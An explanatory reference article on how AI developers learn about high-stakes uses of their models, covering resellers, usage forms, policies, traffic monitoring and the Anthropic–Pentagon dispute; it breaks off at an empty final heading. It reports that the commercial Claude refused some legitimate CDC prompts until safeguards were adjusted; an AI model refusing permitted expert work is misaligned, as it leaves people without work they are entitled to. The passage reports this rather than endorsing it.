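# How AI developers learn about high-stakes uses of their models, and what makes deployers disclose them

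## What do developers and deployers each know about how a model is used?

Many organisations use the same general-purpose AI model for different kinds of work. The company that makes the model and offers it to others is its developer (EU law says "provider"), and an organisation that uses the model in its own work or product is a deployer. A developer that sells access normally knows who pays for the account, and on some sales routes it can read the model's input and output text. It often does not know what the text is for, who acts on it or what happens if it is wrong. This missing information matters most for high-stakes uses, where a model failure can cause unusually large harm to the deployer or to other people. A developer can learn more by monitoring traffic or by asking customers to describe their use on a form. It can also rely on disclosure, in which the deployer tells it what the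 model does and how much depends on it.

Suppose a developer sells the same model to an advertising firm, which uses it to draft advertisements for shoe shops, and to a hospital, which uses it to draft the instructions patients take home with their medicines. Both customers have ordinary accounts and pay the same rate. The firm can correct a mistake in an advertisement and apologize, but a mistake in the instructions for a blood thinner can kill someone. If the developer reads the traffic, it will see drug names in the hospital's requests and shoes in the firm's, but it will not learn whether a pharmacist checks each sheet before a patient sees it, or whether the hospital is only testing the model on invented patients.

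When Anthropic studied its customers, it could see only part of how they used its Claude models. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its researchers sampled 998,481 "tool calls", the steps in which a model operates other software, and had Claude score each for risk from 1 to 10. Fetching patients' medical records averaged 4.4, which put it among the riskier activities. But the researchers could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and they suspected that many of the riskiest-looking actions were tests. They also could not see whether a person later reviewed Claude's output. The method excluded activities that only a few customers engaged in, so it would have missed an unusual use at a single hospital.

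### From the developer to the person affected

Other companies often stand between the developer and the hospital. A cloud reseller may offer the model alongside its computing services. An integrator, a company that builds a developer's model into a product for deployers, may sell the hospital a complete system for discharging patients. The result affects the patient, who had no part in producing it.

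Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use them. The organisations that use the models best understand the consequences of a failure, but may never hear of weaknesses already found further up the supply chain. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes the general point that each party can usually see and control only the components it manages. A hospital that buys discharge software may not know which company's model runs inside it. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, find that users can often see little of what happens upstream, although large corporate buyers can have real influence over developers.

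*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026), written with staff of an Italian bank, describes a case in which a bank builds another company's model into software for ranking job applicants. The bank's human resources department uses the software, and the ranking affects the applicants. The EU's AI Act requires the developer to give the bank certain facts about the model, and the bank gives its human resources department instructions for use. These documents help the bank understand the model, but because they only pass down the chain, the developer doesn't learn from them how many applicants the software rejects.

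News of harm does not reliably reach developers either. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents in which an AI system caused harm with the securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the system. The companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

### Who knows the use on each route

How much a developer can see depends on how the model reaches the customer. A developer sees most in its own application, because it runs the whole product. Anthropic, for example, can follow a piece of work from start to finish in Claude Code, its programming tool. But a developer can't see what happens outside the application. If a nurse pastes a patient's chart into a chat window and copies out the answer, the developer can't see what the nurse does with it.

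Many businesses connect their own software directly to the model through a programming interface (API). The developer processes every request, but the requests arrive separately, and Anthropic has no reliable way to group them into the sessions they came from. Some customers also have a contract term called zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their inputs and outputs after returning the answer. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, this term does not cover its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, unless the company expressly agrees, and Anthropic keeps their traffic for 30 days. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic stores the results of its safety classifiers, which automatically label suspicious requests.

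Anthropic would learn a little more from the hospital in the example. American health-privacy law requires a special agreement before an outside company handles patient records, so Anthropic would know from the agreement that the hospital is working with health data. It would not know the task, because the same agreement covers appointment letters and dosing instructions, and an eligible customer can accept it online without talking to a salesperson.

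When a cloud company resells a model, how much the developer can see depends on who operates the model. Microsoft says that on its Foundry service, Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, although the customer buys through a Microsoft account. Google sells one version that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. On its Bedrock service, Amazon operates the model itself, copying the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts, according to *Data protection* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

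When Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, AWS told customers that they had to let it share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. For every earlier Claude model, that material had stayed inside Amazon, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Amazon has since dropped the sharing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon now keeps the traffic of the newest Claude models for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review it, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, but none of it goes to Anthropic. If Amazon's filters suggest a breach of the rules, Amazon may email the customer to ask about its use, and it can suspend a customer who does not answer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. So if the hospital uses Claude through Amazon, Amazon is the company that can ask it about its use.

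When a hospital uses a model through an integrator's product, the developer's customer is the integrator, and the developer may have no dealings with the hospital. The developer sometimes learns the general field of use, because integrators often adapt a model to their trade. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this as joint work, in which the developer supplies the model and the computing power and the downstream firm brings specialist data and expertise. Integrators also sometimes advertise the use. Microsoft's announcement of Claude on Foundry quotes an employee of Everstar, which serves the nuclear industry, crediting the service with cutting a safety analysis from 200 days of human work to one. Anyone can conclude from this that the stakes are high, but how much weight a plant operator puts on the finished analysis is known to the operator and perhaps to Everstar.

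A developer may see nothing of how its model is used on a government's isolated network. Since 2025 American defence agencies have used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that a filter on Claude Gov scores prompts for risk but that Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic cannot directly see how the defence department uses the model, and it has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which the court calls "a purely contractual limit".

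Some developers publish their models as downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can run these on their own machines without an account, and the developer has no traffic to inspect, so a hospital may be the only party that knows it has downloaded a model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts more than two million models on Hugging Face, the best-known public library of model weights, and cites research finding that the links between models and the products built on them are often implicit and poorly tracked.

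### Stakes and private information

The stakes of a use are the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Say the advertising firm has a 10 percent chance each year of an error that costs $20,000. Its stakes are $2,000 a year. If the hospital has a 2 percent chance of an error that costs $10 million, counting the injury to the patient as well as the hospital's own losses, its stakes are $200,000 a year. The hospital is five times less likely to suffer a harmful error, and its stakes are still a hundred times larger. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

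Multiplying the two numbers hides how large a single loss could be. A one-in-50,000 chance of losing $100 million also comes to $2,000 a year, but nobody would treat it like a botched advertisement, because one loss of that size can bankrupt whoever has to pay. A high-stakes use is therefore one where the possible harm is unusually large, however rare it may be. The term is broader than "high-risk" in the EU's AI Act, a legal category with a fixed list of uses that includes recruitment.

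Nobody can judge the stakes of using a model from the model alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. The chance of harm depends on how often the model gets the task wrong and how often its mistakes go uncaught. A developer may have good evidence on error rates, at least for tasks it has tested. The hospital knows whether a pharmacist reads every sheet or only a sample, how many patients receive a sheet, and which drugs the sheets cover.

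Economists call this private information, meaning something that one party to a deal knows and the other cannot observe. It can be imprecise. The hospital could not reliably estimate its own 2 percent, and it may guess far too low if it has never heard of some weakness in the model. But it still knows much more than the developer about everything that happens after the model produces its text. The developer could not learn this by reading the traffic, because a teacher writing an exam for pharmacy students could send a request identical to the hospital's.

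### What a developer could do if it knew

A developer that knew about the hospital's use could test the model on medication instructions before a patient relied on them, including difficult cases such as children's doses or patients with failing kidneys. It could add safeguards, such as blocking any instruction sheet that no pharmacist has approved. It could also offer support, such as a warning before it replaces the model with a new version and a named person to call when something goes wrong. A higher price could cover the cost of these measures. Or the developer could decide that the model is not good enough for the job and refuse the sale.

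In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, once Anthropic became aware of this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Anthropic's general safeguards were too strict for a customer with expert staff and a good reason to ask, and the company could loosen them only after it learned who was asking and why. But Anthropic would not lift its ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, saying its training and testing did not show the model to be safe for either use.

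Testing a model for every customer as if each were a hospital can cost a developer more than the harm it prevents. Suppose the developer has 100 customers, of which 99 resemble the advertising firm and one is the hospital. Testing the model for one customer's use costs $50,000 and halves that customer's chance of harm. The test prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year for the hospital but only $1,000 for an advertising firm. Testing for all 100 customers would cost $5 million and prevent $199,000 of expected harm a year. If the developer cannot tell the customers apart, it does better to test for none of them than for all of them. The hospital then goes without a test that would have prevented harm worth twice the test's cost.

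The argument applies only to care that a developer has to repeat for each customer. A developer pays once to train a model to make fewer mistakes, and every customer benefits, so this isn't wasteful. For care that has to be repeated, standard advice on risk supports the argument. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which recommends spending effort in proportion to expected harm. A developer can do that only if it has some idea of where the harm would occur.

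### Three forms of liability

If the hospital's instructions injure a patient, the law offers several ways to make someone pay, and they depend on knowledge to different degrees.

If the developer promised the hospital a certain level of performance and did not deliver it, the hospital can claim its losses for breach of contract, subject to whatever the agreement excludes or caps. Courts also limit such claims to losses the parties could have foreseen when they made the deal. Contracts mostly bind only those who signed them, so a hospital that bought from an integrator has its claim against the integrator. The patient usually has no contract with the developer.

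A patient can sue for negligence without having a contract with the defendant, who could be the hospital, the integrator or the developer. The patient has to show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, breached that duty and so caused the injury. What counts as reasonable depends heavily on what the defendant knew or ought to have found out. Reed and colleagues similarly say that responsibility for the failures of machines in general is not absolute, and depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the responsible party took.

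Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product is liable for injuries the defect causes, even if it took every reasonable care. In practice, strict liability differs less from negligence than this suggests, because many American courts decide whether a design or warning was defective by considering foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives. American courts have disagreed over whether software is a product, while the EU's 2024 product liability directive expressly includes it.

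## How do developers find out about high-stakes uses today?

Developers can ask customers how they use a model, or monitor its traffic. Sometimes a customer, a journalist or a court tells them about a use. In 2026 the large American developers ask ordinary customers very little, and they monitor mainly for people who want to do harm. They can easily miss a hospital that lawfully uses a model for high-stakes work.

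### Asking customers

OpenAI used to require businesses to submit their applications and wait for approval. The change log in its *Usage policies* (2026) shows that this procedure, called App Review, was in place by March 2022. OpenAI dropped the wait in October 2022. Two weeks later it stopped requiring businesses to register their applications at all, and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring instead. It released ChatGPT three weeks after that. OpenAI gave no reason in the log, but such a system requires someone to read every application, and a customer can still use an approved application for a new purpose.

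Anthropic still asks customers about their intended use on one sales route, Amazon's Bedrock service. A new customer must fill in a "First Time Use" form before it can send a request to most Claude models, a condition AWS describes as unique to Anthropic. AWS's *Request access to models* lists the form's six fields: the company's name, its website, its industry, a separate field for industries not on the menu, whether the users are inside or outside the company, and a description of the intended use.

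The description can run to 8,192 characters, more than a thousand words. The hospital from the earlier example could use that space to explain which drugs its instruction sheets cover and who checks them. But the form has no field for what happens if the model is wrong, and applicants have a reason to be brief. On a copy that the U.S. Census Bureau filled in, the instruction beside the description is not to share personal or "IP" information. The bureau listed its industry as government and its users as internal employees, which would fit a tool for drafting emails as well as one for checking population figures.

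AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, before anyone could read it. (On Amazon's separate cloud for the US government, the answers can lead to a refusal.) A customer files the form only once, and a large organisation can file it for all its accounts. Suppose a hospital group signs up so that its marketing office can write newsletters, and a year later its wards start using Claude for dosing instructions. The marketing office's form covers the wards too, and nobody has to update it. Customers who connect through one particular Bedrock address do not have to file the form at all.

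### Checks on restricted uses

Developers ask for more information when a customer wants access to something they restrict. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that want its most advanced models (Singh 2025, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*). Someone from the organisation submits a government-issued identity document, which OpenAI may compare with a selfie. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for a banned customer to come back under another name. When a hospital completes the check, OpenAI learns the name of a person there but nothing about the hospital's work.

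A customer has to disclose more when it needs the developer's permission for a particular use. OpenAI requires its own review and approval before anyone uses its models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. When it considers an exception to its rules, it looks at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Companies also need its approval to run a platform that gives other companies direct access to its models, but not to build a model into their own product. Anthropic's safeguards may block legitimate work in computer security and the life sciences, so it runs programs through which customers in those fields can apply to have the safeguards adjusted.

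These procedures come closest to disclosure as this reference uses the word, because the customer explains its purpose before it gets access. They work because the developer withholds something from ordinary accounts. The hospital has no reason to apply, since an ordinary account already lets it draft instructions for a blood thinner.

### Conditions for high-risk uses

For most dangerous but lawful uses, developers set conditions in their usage policies and rely on customers to meet them. Anthropic's current conditions took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk. They apply both to direct customers and to those who buy through a cloud company or reseller.

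Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven areas in which a recommendation about an individual counts as high-risk, including medical treatment, credit, insurance, hiring and immigration status. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or before anyone acts on it. The customer must also tell the affected person that AI produced the recommendation. Separate conditions cover equipment that acts on a model's output without human approval, such as a pump that adjusts a drug dose. A qualified person must be able to watch and stop the pump, and the pump or a controller that doesn't depend on the model must enforce the maximum dose.

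OpenAI forbids customers from automating "high-stakes actions" in twelve areas without human review, and from giving tailored advice that requires a licence without involving a licensed professional. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights in high-risk fields, unless a human supervises them.

| Developer | What the conditions cover | What the customer must do | When the developer must approve in advance |
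|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recommendations about individuals in 11 areas, and 6 kinds of physical action | Have a qualified person review them, tell the people affected, and keep equipment under human control | When a customer wants adjusted safeguards, or a government wants different limits |
| OpenAI | High-stakes actions in 12 areas | Have a human review them | For national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for platforms that pass on direct access |
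| Google | Automated decisions that harm individual rights in fields such as health care, finance and employment | Have a human supervise them | No such rule in the policy |

None of the three policies requires an ordinary customer to tell the developer about a high-risk use. Under Anthropic's rules, the hospital would have to tell the patient about the AI, but it would not have to name Claude or Anthropic, or notify Anthropic.

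The hospital also decides for itself whether the conditions apply. Recommending a dose is high-risk under Anthropic's policy, but explaining a decision that a qualified person has already given the patient is not, as long as the explanation adds no new recommendation. If a doctor has prescribed the blood thinner and Claude only rewrites the prescription in plain English, the hospital could reasonably conclude that the sheet needs no reviewer. But if Claude mistakenly writes "twice a day" instead of "once a day", the sheet can do as much harm as a wrong prescription.

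Anthropic has changed which uses face extra requirements more than once. In 2024 it introduced extra requirements for software that was built on its models and affected health care decisions or legal guidance. In 2025 it explained that the requirements covered only output that reached consumers, not dealings between businesses. A company that sold banks software for ranking job applicants could have argued that the rules did not apply to it. The 2026 version applies to anyone who uses Claude to rank candidates.

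A customer can accept the terms without reading them. According to AWS, a customer on Bedrock agrees to the licence for another company's model by sending its first request, and AWS advises organisations that want to study the terms first to block the model until they have. The person who sends that request may be an engineer trying out the service. This agreement gives the developer grounds to suspend a customer that breaks the rules, but it is poor evidence that a pharmacist is reading the sheets, so the developer has to look at what customers do.

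### Watching the traffic

Developers run classifiers on requests and answers. Anthropic uses some of them to block or limit an answer while the model is producing it, and others to find customers it may need to warn or suspend. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a combination of automated systems and human review.

These systems look for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes the company's newest monitoring scheme, gives as examples attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. A hospital's request to explain a blood thinner to a patient should trigger none of these, because the hospital is using the model honestly, even though a mistake could harm the patient.

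Developers learn about ordinary use by summarising conversations in bulk. Anthropic described its system for this, Clio, in December 2024 (Tamkin, McCain et al.). Nobody at the company has to read the conversations. Claude writes a short summary of what the user wanted in each one, leaving out names and other private details. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and an algorithm uses these lists to group the summaries. Claude then writes a title and description for each group based on a sample of its summaries.

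Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, because a small group could identify someone, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Claude then arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with "health" and work down to something like "explaining prescriptions to patients". The hospital's requests might be in that group with those of nursing students and worried relatives. An analyst would see the size of the group, but not that the hospital was printing the answers and handing them out.

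Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy in a test on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew. They then ran it on a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude's app, where coding, writing and research were the most common uses. Clio therefore works well for measuring what people ask about, but its design makes it poorly suited to finding a single customer with an unusual use.

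Anthropic has since applied the approach to businesses. For the *Anthropic Economic Index* report of September 2025, Appel, McCrory and colleagues studied a million conversations from Claude's app and a million records of traffic from business customers' software. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 44 percent of the business traffic and 36 percent of the app's conversations. Tasks typical of business and financial jobs made up about 3 percent of the app's conversations. The 2026 study of tool calls, described earlier, came closer to measuring stakes by scoring each action for risk.

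OpenAI's largest published study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), covers consumers and leaves out business accounts, which a hospital or bank would use. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated classifiers on messages from about 1.1 million conversations and put 5.7 percent of them under health, fitness, beauty or self-care. This shows that health questions are common, but the category includes questions about skin cream as well as chest pain. The study had no separate category for legal or financial questions.

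### Why the text does not show the decision

Better categories would not solve the problem, because they would still group together requests as alike as the hospital's and the pharmacy teacher's. The stakes can differ even within one company. Suppose an insurer asks Claude to summarize a claim file and list any grounds for refusal. In one office, an employee reads the summary, opens the file and decides the claim. In another, the insurer's software refuses every claim for which Claude finds at least two grounds. Anthropic receives the same request and returns the same answer in both cases.

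Anthropic's rules exempt internal summaries that are not the final recommendation. Determining the outcome of a claim is high-risk and normally needs a qualified reviewer, though an insurer may pay a claim in full without one. Whether the insurer has complied depends on what its own software or employees do with the model's output, so Anthropic could read all the traffic and still not know.

Traffic contains hints about high-stakes uses. Businesses usually give a model standing instructions with each request, and these often describe the product, so an instruction to write discharge sheets for patients would strongly suggest a medical use. Thousands of claim files an hour would suggest that nobody reads each answer carefully. But a hospital would probably use the same instructions in a trial run, and an insurer might process its files overnight and have staff review them in the morning. A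 developer could use such hints to decide which customers to ask, but would still need to ask them.

### Hearing from others

Customers often explain a use because the model will not do what they want. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, mentioned earlier, got attention after Claude refused some of its prompts. In 2025 contractors working with federal law enforcement asked Anthropic for exceptions to its policy, according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*. Anthropic learned of the intended use before it began because the contractors needed its consent, and it refused to allow some tasks, including surveillance of American citizens. A hospital that has no trouble producing its sheets with the model lacks this reason to contact the developer.

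Users can also report bad answers. Anthropic provides an email address and a thumbs-down button for output that seems inaccurate or harmful. A nurse using Claude's own app can press the button when she spots a wrong dose. If she is using an integrator's discharge software, she is more likely to complain to the company that sold it, which may not pass the complaint on. These reports depend on someone noticing the error, so they are least likely where nobody checks the answers. The law requires some deployers to report serious incidents, but they also have to notice them first.

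Lawsuits can reveal what a user did with an answer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, a lawyer researched the law with ChatGPT, and his firm filed a brief citing court decisions that the model had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions. In June 2023, almost four months after the filing, a federal judge in New York fined the two lawyers responsible and their firm $5,000. In the conversation, OpenAI would have seen a person asking about aviation law, as a student might, but the court record showed that a client's case depended on the answers. This use became public only after the harm, and only because the airline's lawyers had a reason to check the citations, whereas a patient who takes the wrong dose has no opponent checking the instructions.

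Journalists sometimes find out about a use earlier. In September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a large American utility had planned to test whether Anthropic's Fable model could run its core power infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, the utility dropped the plan because Anthropic would not irrevocably commit to keeping none of its data.

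### Customers who want developers to see less

The utility was objecting to a rule that Anthropic had introduced three months earlier, on June 9, 2026. Many businesses had used Claude under zero data retention, but the rule required conversations with Anthropic's most capable models to be stored for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that its systems can detect some attacks and espionage campaigns only by comparing many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and Anthropic records each time they do. Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

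Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes Anthropic's prediction that its data retention requirement would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow. Microsoft restricted Fable 5 inside the company. Banks, health care providers and law firms found they could not adopt the new models without breaking privacy rules, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In August OpenAI announced its own way of combining zero data retention with safety checks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, so customers had an alternative.

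Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Later that month, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large firms doing sensitive work were still demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use. NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears* describes three firms' responses. The software company Palantir pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable promise of zero data retention before it would offer Claude through its own products. The chipmaker Nvidia kept Claude to less sensitive tasks and used its own models for internal work. Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, barred its staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work.

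These accounts rest partly on unnamed sources, and none of the companies immediately commented to Reuters. The companies mainly feared that developers would learn from their trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do not train models on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. C Spire, a telecoms company whose contracts already forbid such training, was still worried, according to Tom's Hardware. The contracts let both developers collect technical usage data, which C Spire believed could show which of its applications were connected to the models. A developer would need that kind of information to work out what a customer uses a model for.

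Under the compromise, the customer can keep the 30 days of prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Metz reports that the cloud company occasionally runs Anthropic's software over the stored data, for about 15 minutes at a time, to look for signs of sophisticated attacks. If the software finds something, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversation and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated company's own staff must therefore work through the alerts.

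The first customers got an early version of the system on November 23. Until the system is widely available, eligible organisations can use Claude Fable 5.2 for internal work with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply to their traffic. OpenAI is testing a more radical method, called private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its models process them.

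Anthropic's compromise may do little to hinder catching attackers, since the software still searches the stored data, but it is worse for learning about high-stakes uses. A tool like Clio needs conversations that the developer can process, so customers who keep their data to themselves are likely to be missing from the usage studies. Many of them are banks, hospitals and law firms, so published figures for business use will probably undercount the work in which mistakes do the most harm. The scheme may also lead customers to use the models for more of this work. One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement said the safeguards let it use AI in sensitive, regulated parts of its business where it previously could not.

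Anthropic designed the privacy scheme with more than 100 customers, and learned that some handle privileged legal material or drug-safety reports that only their own trained staff may see. To get the new terms, customers must complete a form so that Anthropic can confirm they are eligible, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. Anthropic also has to switch on zero data retention itself for companies that use its programming tool. A hospital that wants its data kept private therefore has to contact Anthropic, which could then ask what the model is for and who checks its answers.

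## What does the dispute over the Pentagon's use of Claude show?

A developer that cannot see how a customer uses its model can ask. In early 2026 an Anthropic executive seems to have done so after an American military operation. The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, later cited the question among its reasons for excluding the company. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the lawsuits made public facts that developers and customers doing sensitive work normally keep private.

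### What Anthropic could see

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners, and some defence contractors built Claude into their own products. The Pentagon's uses included intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive.

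The partners agreed to a special usage policy. By January 2026 it was looser than the commercial policy and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce these bans by technical means or see how the Department used the model. It also could not alter an installed model or switch it off. Before installing a new version, the Department and outside cloud companies tested it on prompts that imitated real tasks. Anthropic would have learned a lot about the intended uses from those prompts, but it did not run or supervise the tests and only responded to the Department's feedback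 and requests.

Most of these findings rest on a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had a motive to play down its access, because the Department had accused it of possibly keeping a back door into its models. But the government controlled the systems and had reason to contradict Ramasamy, yet it offered no evidence against his statement. It also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model.

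In February 2026 a press report claimed that Anthropic had visibility into classified use. Judge Lin found that it had no direct visibility. Contractors may still have sometimes told Anthropic what they were doing, but a developer could not search such secondhand accounts afterwards. In June 2026 Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played in a strike on an Iranian school, a question the company could have looked into if it had the prompts.

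### The question about an operation

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. According to press reports that Anthropic put into the court record, the company then raised concerns with Palantir, a software contractor, about the role of its technology in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives this account, quoting the appeal court's opinion. Judge Lin's order mentions only a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a company that supplied the Department with operational software, and does not name the company or the operation.

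AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* argues that President Trump and the country's top general described the raid in enough detail to give anyone paying attention at Anthropic good reason to ask whether Claude had been involved. Anthropic had no logs to check, so asking a contractor was an obvious step.

The Department saw the comment as a warning. On March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo that became the government's whole case. He wrote that the contractor's agreement clearly permitted the use, and that Anthropic had questioned it during active military operations. In his view, this raised serious concern that Anthropic might disable its software.

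Anthropic suggested that the Department had misunderstood. Before the government acted, Amodei had told the Department that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that situation, and the government does not dispute this. He also wrote in his February statement that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

Nobody has established in court what the executive said. Judge Lin noted that the comment could have concerned Claude's ability to do the task, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. A developer that asks how well its model performed may be looking for faults to fix, while one that asks whether the task was right may be considering refusing the next one. Michael was describing a conversation between two companies, and Judge Lin cited no account from anyone who took part. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the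 use.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute over contract terms began before the raid. In the autumn of 2025 the Department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Drawing on his knowledge of the model, Amodei said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

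According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Department could call the company in real time to seek an exception to a ban. Michael's memo called this a demand for an approval role in operational decisions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself.

Developers already use similar procedures for other restricted work. A company that wants permission to study a dangerous virus faces some paperwork and a delay, but an officer in the middle of an operation would have to describe a classified mission to a private company and wait for the answer. The exception procedure would have given Anthropic detailed knowledge of the uses it worried about most, and the Department had strong reasons to avoid it.

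Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until the evening of February 27 to accept the term. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the two designations in separate courts.

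### Two courts, two statutes

On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin set aside the label under the first statute, Section 3252, and ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims against the Department. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that Congress aimed it at covert acts, which do not include openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and that it gave the company no chance to respond beforehand.

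The judge also reasoned that many technology suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked the Department questions and publicly explained why it refused the terms. She held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary when it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

On September 25 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Writing for the majority, Judge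 Gregory Katsas accepted that the company meant well but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch. The majority answered that the Department would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic would train each of them. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. In its view, the Department excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, and the company's public advocacy played no part.

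Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covered only subversive or deceptive acts. Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The appeal court's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252, so the two courts can both be right about their statutes. But Judge Lin thought the Department was punishing public criticism, while the appeal court thought it was responding to the refused term.

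The Department may therefore still keep Claude out of its systems and the work its contractors do for it, though the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

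### A promise that nobody can check

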